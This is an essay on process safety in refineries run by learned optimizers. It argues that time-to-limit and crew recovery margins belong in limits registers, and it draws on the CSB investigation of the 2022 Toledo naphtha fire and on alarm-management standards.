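The assumption was reasonable while crews chose the operating points. Operators who found a drum hard to control at 80% full would usually run it lower, even if the register allowed 80%, because they would have to deal with any upset themselves. Their habits weren't always good, as the overfilled tower at Texas City shows, but they tended to keep the plant in states the crew knew. A learned optimizer doesn't avoid unfamiliar or hard-to-control states unless someone builds that into its constraints or score.

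### Three states inside the same limit

Suppose a drum collects liquid between two units and has a safe operating limit of 90% full. The optimizer adjusts the flows in and out. If it stops, the valves stay where they are, and any mismatch between the two flows begins to fill or empty the drum. The time available before the drum reaches its limit is:

**time to limit = (limit − present level) ÷ rate of rise**

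The crew needs 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it, act and stop the rise.

| Level when the optimizer stops | Rate of rise | Time to limit | After a 15-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% a minute | 40 minutes | 25 minutes to spare |
| 80% | 2.5% a minute | 4 minutes | 11 minutes too late |
| 80% | 0.5% a minute | 20 minutes | 5 minutes to spare |

All three states are inside the limit, and the register entry is the same for each. An optimizer might well move the plant toward a fuller drum and a higher throughput, because the extra liquid keeps the next unit supplied and the throughput earns money. Higher throughput also makes any mismatch between the flows larger, so the level rises faster.

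Lowering the limit on the drum level would not solve the problem by itself. When the drum is at 80%, the crew can recover from a slow rise but not a fast one. If the crew takes 15 minutes to respond, the highest level from which they can recover is 75% when the drum fills at 1% a minute and 52.5% when it fills at 2.5% a minute.

Repeating the alarm calculation described earlier for the new conditions would reveal this. At the old rate of 1% a minute, the engineer would have set the alarm at 75%. If the optimizer then holds the drum at 80%, the alarm will sound all day, and somebody will probably ask to raise it. An alarm at 85% would give the crew two minutes' warning if the level rose at 2.5% a minute.

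### What the register leaves out

Whether the crew could bring the drum back also depends on several things that a register entry does not record:

- The time to limit in the present state. This changes with the feed rate and with the position of every valve that affects the flows.
- Controllers that are already at the end of their range. Suppose an outlet valve can pass 100 cubic metres an hour. If it is passing 60 and the inflow rises by 10, the controller opens it further and the level stays steady. If it is already passing 98, the drum starts to fill. The level could be 50% in both cases before the change.
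- Alarm settings tuned to old conditions. A setting that once gave 15 minutes' warning may now give two, and a new instrument may show a different reading for the same level.
- Crew familiarity. The 15 minutes may come from a drill in a state the crew knew well, and diagnosis usually takes longer in a strange one.
- The settings left at handover. The crew inherits bypasses, closed valves, hidden alarms and controllers in manual that they did not choose.

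Some of this information exists elsewhere. The control screens show valve positions, the training files list drills, and the shift log should cover the handover. But nobody is required to combine it for the plant's current state.

### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers and caused about $597 million in damage, including loss of use. No learned optimizer was involved. Equipment faults, operators and conventional controls had put the plant into the state that the night shift inherited, and several variables had been beyond their alarm settings for much of the day. The case is useful because investigators recorded, often minute by minute, what a crew managed to do with a plant in a configuration they had never run. This account comes from the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

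The refinery's crude tower was a large distillation column whose lightest liquid product, naphtha, collected in an overhead drum. The naphtha normally went to a hydrotreater and to a gas plant, where a tower used it to absorb sulfur compounds from gas. The treated gas then flowed to a mix drum that supplied fuel gas to furnaces and boilers around the refinery. Naphtha could also go to storage, but that route was normally closed.

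#### How the hydrotreater came to shut down

The trouble began the evening before, when a board operator partly closed the overhead drum's water drain valve to send more water to another unit. During that year's maintenance shutdown, the refinery had replaced the instrument that measured the water level. Water now spilled into the naphtha at a reading of 69%, rather than 100% as with the old instrument. The people who reviewed the change had missed this difference, so nobody had told the operators. The reading levelled off at 69% shortly before midnight, and water began to flow out with the naphtha.

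The water upset the gas plant's tower, which sent surges of liquid through the heat exchangers ahead of the hydrotreater. A relief valve opened at about 3:20 a.m. Soon after 7:00, another began opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. At 7:48, outside operators asked to bypass the affected exchanger. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, approved this at 7:55, but a leak had just started and blocked the operators' way to the bypass valve. At 8:12, a drain line broke off.

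About 64,000 pounds of naphtha escaped but did not ignite. Operators shut down the hydrotreater and put the gas plant into what they called bypass. The bypass was incomplete because it left an open path from the gas plant's tower to the mix drum.

#### The state the night shift inherited

The crude tower kept running, and its naphtha could go only to storage. For most of the time between 1:30 and 3:30 p.m., the control valve to storage was fully or almost fully open, yet the level in the overhead drum stayed above its highest alarm. The tower's pressure was above its alarm setting for about eight hours and opened relief valves at least 11 times.

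Between 3:00 and 4:00, refinery leaders and process engineers discussed shutting down the crude unit or putting it on circulation, which stops the feed but keeps oil moving through the unit with the furnace cooler than normal. They decided to keep the unit running. One participant wrote an email summarizing the meeting but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that the night shift heard about the actions agreed there.

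The night shift arrived at about 4:30. Its coordinator told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical guidance for operating it that way. Two board operators shared the console. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other had six years' experience and had come in to help.

At 4:56, light crude made up about a third of the tower's feed. A board operator cut it to zero within 14 minutes, expecting this to reduce naphtha production. A pump automatically supplied more heavy crude to keep the total feed constant. The abrupt change reached the tower about 40 minutes later and made the problem worse. Temperatures rose, the tower's cooling flows failed one after another, and a surge of vapour condensed into the overhead drum.

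The drum's level rose from 47% to 89% in five minutes. The high-level alarm, set at 68%, sounded less than two minutes before the level reached 89%. A reading of 47% would have looked normal, although the tower had only one outlet for its naphtha and had already overwhelmed it once that afternoon. The change of feed started the surge, but a crew with the hydrotreater running could have sent the liquid somewhere else.

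#### The hour before the fire

The valve to storage was already wide open. If the drum overfilled, liquid could reach a compressor and shut down another unit. The board operators looked for space elsewhere and saw that a vessel after the gas plant was only 36% full, so at 5:41 one of them opened the valve that sent naphtha to the gas plant. They did not know that the day shift had closed a valve at the bottom of the gas plant's tower, blocking the route to that vessel. The CSB thought the tower would probably have overflowed even with that valve open, but more slowly.

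A board operator also shelved the tower's two high-level alarms, using a normal feature of the control system that hides alarms temporarily. By 6:09, naphtha was overflowing from the tower through the bypass and into the mix drum. The mix drum's high-level alarm, marked as high priority, sounded at 6:10. The console received 55 alarms over the next seven minutes, and most of that time passed before a board operator radioed the outside operators to drain the drum as fast as they could.

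Draining vessels was routine, and the operators believed the liquid was the usual non-flammable solution of amine and water. The drain to the flare system could remove naphtha only about half as fast as it was flowing in. At 6:20, black smoke from a furnace showed that naphtha had passed through the mix drum into the fuel system, and at 6:27 the coordinator ordered a refinery shutdown.

Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, one of them a trainee, had stayed to finish draining the drum. They opened small valves that released liquid onto the ground. This made one level reading fall to zero, as if the drum were empty. They then removed a cover from a larger valve and opened the valve. Nobody in the control room knew. At 6:39, a nearby gas detector sounded its horn, but a configuration error had disabled its alarm in the control room. The vapour ignited at 6:46, and both men died of their burns.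 At 7:04, a board operator realized where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve to the gas plant.

#### When to stop troubleshooting

The CSB defines an "abnormal situation" as a disturbance that the control system cannot handle, so that a person has to intervene. By that definition, the crews had faced one abnormal situation after another since the previous evening. The refinery's policy for such situations covered only a short list of cases, such as losing an instrument that affected a safety system or bypassing equipment without a procedure. Because procedures existed for bypassing the gas plant and for sending naphtha to storage, neither action counted as abnormal.

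No procedure covered the loss of all the tower's cooling flows or gave a point at which the crew should stop trying to save the unit. A board operator told investigators that it had seemed like a "normal upset" and that he had thought "we can get this". Operators had written authority to shut down an unsafe unit, but the CSB considers this a last resort because it requires one person to disagree with a group during a stressful event. After the fire, the refinery's new owner wrote criteria for shutting down the tower or putting it on circulation. If the day shift had followed them, the tower would have been in a safe state before noon.

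At Toledo, procedures covered taking the hydrotreater and the gas plant out of service, but not running the crude tower without them. An optimizer that keeps every variable inside its own limit can leave a crew in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because the Toledo crew had a plant that had been unstable for hours, whereas an optimizer that fails on an ordinary day would often leave a stable one.

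### Alarm load

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. on the day of the fire, one console at Toledo received 3,712 alarms, or about one every 12 seconds. The usual benchmark comes from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of industrial plant owners and operators. Under this benchmark, an operator should receive no more than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation. After a major upset, EEMUA considers 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes hard to cope with, and more than 100 excessive. Many companies call more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes an alarm flood. Between the start of the night shift and the fire, the Toledo console received 24 to 281 alarms in each 10-minute period.

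During an alarm flood, operators can miss the alarm that would help them most. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum. It sounded 22 times in one minute and pointed directly to the source of the liquid, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The 15 minutes in the drum example would therefore not hold during an alarm flood. At Toledo, about six minutes passed between the mix drum's alarm and the radio call. In the state four minutes from the limit, a delay that long would have let the level pass 90% before anyone left the control room.

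Monthly averages are a poor guide to this risk. In January and February 2022, the Toledo console averaged about five alarms an hour, which met BP's target. The International Society of Automation recommends in its alarm standard that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One percent of a month is about seven hours, which could all fall on the same shift. The CSB asked the society to add targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate.

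Sites can reduce their alarm load considerably. *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* (Oil & Gas Journal, July 2026) describes how engineers at Romania's largest refinery used Emerson's software to find and correct the worst nuisance alarms. Emerson says alarms in normal operation fell from more than 2 million a month to fewer than 50,000, which brought the refinery within EEMUA's guidance.

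A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so the old total averaged at least 463 alarms per period across the refinery, and the new one averages at most about 12. The benchmark applies to each operator, so a total of 50,000 would meet it only if at least 12 operator positions shared the alarms evenly. The article does not give the number of positions. The figures describe normal operation, so they do not indicate how many alarms a crew would face in an upset.

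An optimizer could improve the monthly alarm figure while making the worst hour harder for operators. Suppose it steadies a unit so well that the console receives two alarms an hour, but it holds 30 variables just below their alarm settings. If a pump then fails and disturbs all 30, the operator could receive 30 alarms within a few minutes. A crew that kept those variables further from their settings might have more alarms in a normal week but fewer in the minutes after the pump failed.

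### Automatic shutdown

A process safety engineer might reply that recovery shouldn't depend on people. A safety instrumented system can close a drum's inlet in seconds, however busy the operators are, so the four-minute state would be safe without their help.

When a scenario is fast and well understood, automatic action is clearly better than hoping that a crew will respond in time, and the Toledo case supports this. In 2016, while designing the gas plant, BP's team dropped a proposed interlock that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower's level was high. In 2019, operators facing another upset opened the same valve and sent naphtha into the mix drum, but they closed it before any reached the furnaces. The refinery still did not add automatic protection against the overflow. The CSB concluded that such an interlock would have stopped the overflow without relying on anyone to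 notice it.

An automatic shutdown covers only the scenarios its designers considered. BP's hazard studies for the new gas plant covered a high level in the tower but not an overflow into the mix drum. The refinery's furnaces had automatic shutdowns, but these could act only after liquid had entered the fuel pipes. The tower's relief valves protected it from high pressure but not from overflowing. An optimizer that finds new operating states may find some that no automatic shutdown covers.

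Shutting down one unit also disturbs the units connected to it. The hydrotreater had to stop once the pipe broke, and the CSB thought operators should have acted sooner. But the shutdown removed an outlet for the crude tower's naphtha and started the instability that lasted the rest of the day. That evening, the board operators sent naphtha to the gas plant partly to avoid tripping a compressor.

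Shutdown and restart are hazardous. According to the studies described earlier, about half of major process safety incidents happen in the less than 10% of the time that plants are in transition, so an hour in transition is at least nine times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. Two days of shutting down and restarting after a trip would carry about as much risk as 18 days of normal running. The comparison is rough, because it mixes planned shutdowns with emergencies, but the explosions at Torrance and Superior both happened outside normal operation. A stopped plant may still need people to make it safe, as the partly filled coke drum at Equilon did.

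These hazards don't justify continuing to run through an upset. The CSB lists the failure to shut down the crude unit or put it on circulation among the causes of the Toledo fire. A controlled stop in the morning would have been much safer than the emergency shutdown the coordinator ordered at 6:27 p.m., when naphtha was already in the furnaces.

The four-minute state also removes a layer of protection that the site may be relying on, the operators' response. Suppose the layer of protection analysis for the drum assumes that operators fail to respond once in 10 upsets and that the trip fails once in 100 demands. If the two failures are independent, both happen once in 1,000 upsets. When the crew has no time to act, only the trip remains, and the protection fails once in 100. An optimizer can put the drum in this state while the analysis still counts the operators' response. BP's guidance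 counted an operator's response to an alarm as a layer only if the operator would have enough time in that scenario.

### Earlier warnings and steadier operation

Software can also give operators more time. BIC Magazine describes a pilot project at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where Honeywell's AI-assisted software monitors a delayed coker and warns console operators of developing problems. In preliminary results, the software forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms.

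In the drum example, twelve extra minutes would give the crew 16 minutes instead of 4, just over the 15 it needs. However, five events are a small sample, and an average of 12 minutes could include warnings of 3 minutes and of 25. The article does not report how many warnings were false or how many events the software missed. A forecast is also hard to verify after operators have acted on it, since the event may then never happen. Software that looks for trends in the process may give no warning if an optimizer suddenly loses an input and switches off.

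Steadier control may be the stronger argument for optimizers. At Petromidia, conventional advanced process control calculates new settings for the units every minute. The owner claims this lets the units run at full capacity under stable and predictable conditions, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The learned optimizer at Yokkaichi also reportedly holds its column's level close to target.

A steadier level can leave operators more time to respond, even when the average level is higher. Suppose a crew holds the drum at 60% on average, but the level swings between 45% and 75%, while an optimizer holds it within 2 percentage points of 70%. If the drum then starts to fill at 1 percentage point a minute, it would take at least 15 minutes to reach the 90% limit under the crew's control and at least 18 minutes under the optimizer's.

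The benefit lasts only while the optimizer is running, and steady operation gives the crew fewer upsets to learn from. Inexperience with upsets was already a weakness at Toledo, where the CSB found that board operators often qualified for the crude unit with little or no experience of managing them. The crude tower had no simulator, so they learned on the running plant.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a proof of concept at a petrochemical complex run by Borouge International in Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents detect and resolve abnormal situations for the operator. Honeywell expects this to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced operators run plants as knowledgeably as veterans. If it works, it could prevent upsets that would have overwhelmed a crew. But if the agents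 fail or meet a situation they can't resolve, an operator with less experience and more equipment to watch would have to take over during the upset.

A site therefore has to weigh fewer upsets against harder ones. Suppose a unit run by its crew has 12 upsets a year, and the crew fails to recover from 1% of them before the trip acts, or about one every eight years. An optimizer cuts the upsets to three a year, but leaves the plant in states where the crew would fail to recover from 10% of them, or about one every three years. With these numbers, the optimizer reduces failed recoveries only if the crew fails in less than 4% of the remaining upsets. The excursion log can help a site count its upsets, but few sites have ever had a reason to measure the share that a crew could not recover from.

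## Adding recovery requirements to the limits and change reviews

A site would have a reason to measure that share if its limits register contained recovery requirements. The entries and review trigger described here are a proposal. They use the register, alarm calculations and change forms that a site already has, but no standard or regulator appears to require them in this form, and no plant appears to have published results from trying them.

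### Existing standards and guidance

Engineers already compare the time available with the time needed when they design alarms. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, they need to know how long there is to prevent the consequence and the longest an operator takes to respond, according to Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends alarm settings that let operators finish their response before conditions escalate. If a site counts an alarm as protection against a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator's response as part of the safety function and calls for more training, testing and documentation than an ordinary alarm needs.

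Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, cite EEMUA's recommendation that operators have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm that counts as a layer of protection. They calculated the time available on a distillation column in a para-xylene plant, then checked it in a dynamic simulation. After a valve blocked the vapour outlet, the pressure rose from the high-pressure alarm setting of 0.9 bar gauge to the column's limit of 5.3 bar gauge in well under 20 minutes. They concluded that the alarm was not an effective layer of protection.

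The closest existing practice is a staffing assessment method that Brabazon and Conlin developed for HSE in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (2001). It tests whether a crew could detect a hazardous event, diagnose it and recover in time. For example, assessors compare the longest time an operator may be away from the control room with the shortest time in which a scenario could become unrecoverable. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a guide to the method, defines a scenario as unrecoverable if nobody can intervene to prevent the consequence, for instance because intervening would take too long. The guide also covers automated plants, where automation may compensate for a slow fault and hide its early stages. HSE's *Human factors* lists the method as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

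British inspectors also check this kind of work. The COMAH Competent Authority's inspection guide for major-hazard sites, *Inspecting Human Factors at COMAH Establishments* (2016), says a site that relies on people to prevent major accidents should address human reliability as rigorously as engineering and analyse critical tasks with the staff who perform them. However, human factors regulators report in a talk summary published by EEMUA that inspections often find uncertainty about the action an alarm requires.

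These calculations all start from an alarm setting or a chosen scenario, and engineers may do them only once. Akintoye and Harrow, for example, used the column's design flow rates. If an optimizer later raises the throughput, nothing prompts anyone to repeat the calculation, because the alarm, the scenario and the staffing have not changed.

### A register entry for time to limit

The proposed entry makes the time a variable with a limit. It uses the drum from the earlier example, where the safe operating limit is 90% full and the crew needs 15 minutes to stop a rise in level.

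| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable and mode | Predicted time for the drum to reach 90% full if the optimizer stops now; normal operation |
| Calculation | (90 − present level) ÷ fastest credible rate of rise at the present feed rate, updated every minute |
| Minimum value | 20 minutes |
| Level | Standard below 20 minutes; critical below 15 |
| Reason | The slowest crew needs 15 minutes to stop a rise |
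| Required response | Return level and feed to the last approved set points, each by 1 percentage point a minute. Leave the optimizer balancing the flows meanwhile, unless it is causing the problem |
| Deadline | Back above 20 minutes within half an hour; below 15 minutes, start at once |
| Owner | Unit process engineer |

A minimum of 15 minutes would leave no room for error. With a minimum of 20, the crew still has 15 minutes if the true time is 25% shorter than predicted. Twenty minutes is also the lower end of EEMUA's range. In the drum example, the entry allows the state with 40 minutes and the one with 20, which is exactly at the minimum, and rules out the one with 4.

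The calculation has to assume a disturbance, because if the flows into and out of the drum are equal when the optimizer stops, the level isn't rising and the predicted time is infinite. The engineer could use the fastest rise in the plant's records at a similar feed rate, or a faster one if the process hazard analysis identifies one.

An operator who sees the time to limit fall to four minutes may want to switch the optimizer off, but the four minutes would start then. It is safer to move the drum gradually to an easier state first, because the sudden change of feed at Toledo made that upset worse. Suppose the last approved set points are a level of 60% and a feed rate 20 percentage points lower, at which the fastest credible rise is 1% a minute. If the level, feed and rate of rise all fall steadily from the four-minute state, the operator would have a time to limit of 15 minutes after about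 13 minutes of the move, and of 20 minutes after 16.

For those 13 minutes, the crew could not recover the drum if the optimizer failed, and only the trip would protect it. Engineers should therefore also give the optimizer the minimum as a constraint, so that it avoids such states in the first place:

**maximum level = 90 − 20 × fastest credible rate of rise**

This allows a level of 80% when the drum could fill at 0.5% a minute, 70% at 1%, and 40% at 2.5%.

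The entry uses level names from API RP 584, but it is not an integrity operating window because it protects the crew's ability to respond rather than the equipment. It is useful only for variables that the site expects operators to control. The pressure in Akintoye and Harrow's column rises too fast for a 20-minute minimum to be useful, so the register should name the automatic safeguard instead.

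### Three further entries

Emerson includes valve limits among a plant's operating boundaries. A site could let at most two of a unit's controllers spend over ten minutes with their valves more than 95% or less than 5% open. If more than two do, the optimizer has to reduce the feed. Because this count treats all valves alike, the entry should also name those that must always have room to move, such as the drum's outlet valve.

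The clamp described earlier can limit each set-point move, but small moves add up. An optimizer allowed to raise a heater outlet by 0.5 °F a minute could raise it by 240 °F in an eight-hour shift if no other limit stopped it. A second cap of perhaps 5 °F an hour and 10 °F a shift would give operators time to notice where the unit is going. The cap must not slow a prewritten emergency action.

**Handover state.** The COMAH Competent Authority's guide lists poor shift handover among the causes of past incidents. Before a planned switch-off or a change of shift, the register could require that:

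- each basic controller is in automatic, with its set point equal to the present reading
- the log lists every bypass, hidden alarm and controller left in manual
- the screen shows the shortest time to limit and the last approved set points.

When the optimizer fails without warning, nobody can prepare the plant first, so the control system should always keep the set points and the display ready.

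### A review for the first long run in a new region

The change review described earlier starts when the optimizer spends more than 36 hours a month in states the plant has seldom visited. That test pools all crews' experience. If the column spent 12 hours in one region over two years, all on the same crew's shifts, the region counts as familiar even though the other crews have never run the column there.

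A second trigger could track each crew's experience separately. The site would open a review the first time the optimizer stayed for more than four hours in a region that at least one crew had neither run on the basic controllers nor practised in a simulator. Hours spent watching the optimizer would not count as experience. The Energy Institute warns that automation makes on-the-job training less effective because operators interact less with the plant. The plant would return to its last approved set points at the rate in the register and stay there until the review was finished. If engineers can find the new region in simulation, they can hold the review before the plant operates there.

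The reviewers should ask:

- What is the shortest time to limit in this region, and which disturbance does it assume?
- Which controllers would run out of range first?
- Which alarms would sound, in what order, and how many in the first ten minutes?
- Who has to go where, and would they be available at night with minimum staffing?
- At what point should the crew stop trying to save the unit and shut it down?
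- Does the layer of protection analysis still count on the operators' response?

These questions are easier to answer about a specific event. The Energy Institute suggests specifying details, such as 2 a.m. on a winter Saturday with two operators busy on a pump, and then drawing up a timeline that includes time for walking and radio calls. A typical assessment takes about two hours per scenario.

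HSE expects training to cover upsets and emergencies as well as normal operation. Before a long run in the new region, each crew should therefore practise taking over from the optimizer there, in a simulator if the site has one. At least one practice run should start without warning and include other alarms, and someone should time how long the crew takes to stop the rise. If the slowest crew takes more than 15 minutes, the site has to raise the minimum or keep the optimizer out of the region. Two rules from Brabazon and Conlin's method would also suit this review: a change should not lower the rating of the staffing arrangements, and the site should reassess them within six months.

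### Objections

Limits registers are already long, and every added entry is more work to maintain. Sturgeon's has 645 entries. If each of its five unit groups added ten time-to-limit entries and the three others, the total would rise by 65, or about 10%. Energy Institute notes that assessing more than about ten scenarios for a plant can produce too much data to be useful. Ten time-to-limit entries per unit group should be the maximum, reserved for variables where the hazard analysis relies on operators. Operators don't need to watch all ten, because the screen can be set to show only the shortest time.

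A harder objection to answer is that the predicted time depends on a model that may be wrong. If the true time is 40% shorter than predicted, a predicted 20 minutes is really 12, and the crew will be too late even though the register shows no excursion. The optimizer may exploit the error, as with any inferred variable, so it is safer to predict the time with a simple calculation separate from the training simulator. For a drum, that calculation needs only the vessel's dimensions and the flows, and engineers can compare the result with what happens whenever the optimizer stops. For a reactor whose temperature can run away, the prediction may be too uncertain to use, and a fixed limit with a wide margin would be safer.

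ISA (2016) cautions that human performance can only be estimated and questions whether a designer could confidently assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the consultancy exida, gives a 90% success rate for a trained operator who always monitors the process, has clear indications and has more than 20 minutes to act. Meeting the minimum would therefore still leave about one failure in ten, so the entry cannot replace the trip. Because crews also differ, the site should time several, including inexperienced operators, and use the slowest result. It could instead set a different minimum for each crew, but operators might then think their jobs depended on the drills.

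Tighter limits also reduce production. Suppose the entry costs a site $900,000 a year in lost throughput. In the earlier example of three upsets a year, the crew failed to recover from 10% of them, or 0.3 a year. If the entry cut that to 1%, it would prevent 0.27 failed recoveries a year. If each would have ended in a trip that cost $2 million, the site would save $540,000 a year, which is less than the $900,000 in lost throughput.

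The calculation changes if a release would be catastrophic. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, the entry also prevents about one accident every 370 years. If that accident cost as much as Toledo's, $597 million, preventing it would save an average of about $1.6 million a year, before counting any deaths. The entry is therefore easier to justify where a failed trip could kill people than where the worst outcome is lost production.

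A site can also gain time by shortening the crew's response. If a remotely operated valve saves a five-minute walk, the response falls from 15 minutes to 10. With the same five-minute margin and a fastest credible rise of 1% a minute, the drum could then run at 75% instead of 70%.

### Evidence that would show whether the entries help

The most direct test is a simulator trial in which crews take over from the optimizer in some states that meet the new entries and some that don't, without knowing which is which. If crews recovered from 95% of the states that meet the entries and 70% of those that don't, about 35 runs of each would probably be enough to show the difference. The trial should include states that satisfy every ordinary limit, since the new entries are meant to distinguish among them.

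Each time the optimizer stops, the engineer can use plant records to compare the predicted rate of rise with the actual one and note how long the crew took. But accident and trip counts at a single site will reveal little for years about whether the entries help. With three upsets a year and a 10% chance of failing to recover from each, a site has about a one in five chance of no failures in five years, even if the entries have no effect. Several sites would need to pool their results.

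The trial could also count against the proposal. If crews recover as often from states that breach the entries as from states that meet them, the minimum is too strict or time to limit is the wrong variable. If crews often fail to recover from states that meet the entries, the site has left out something that matters more, such as the number of alarms or the layout of the screens.
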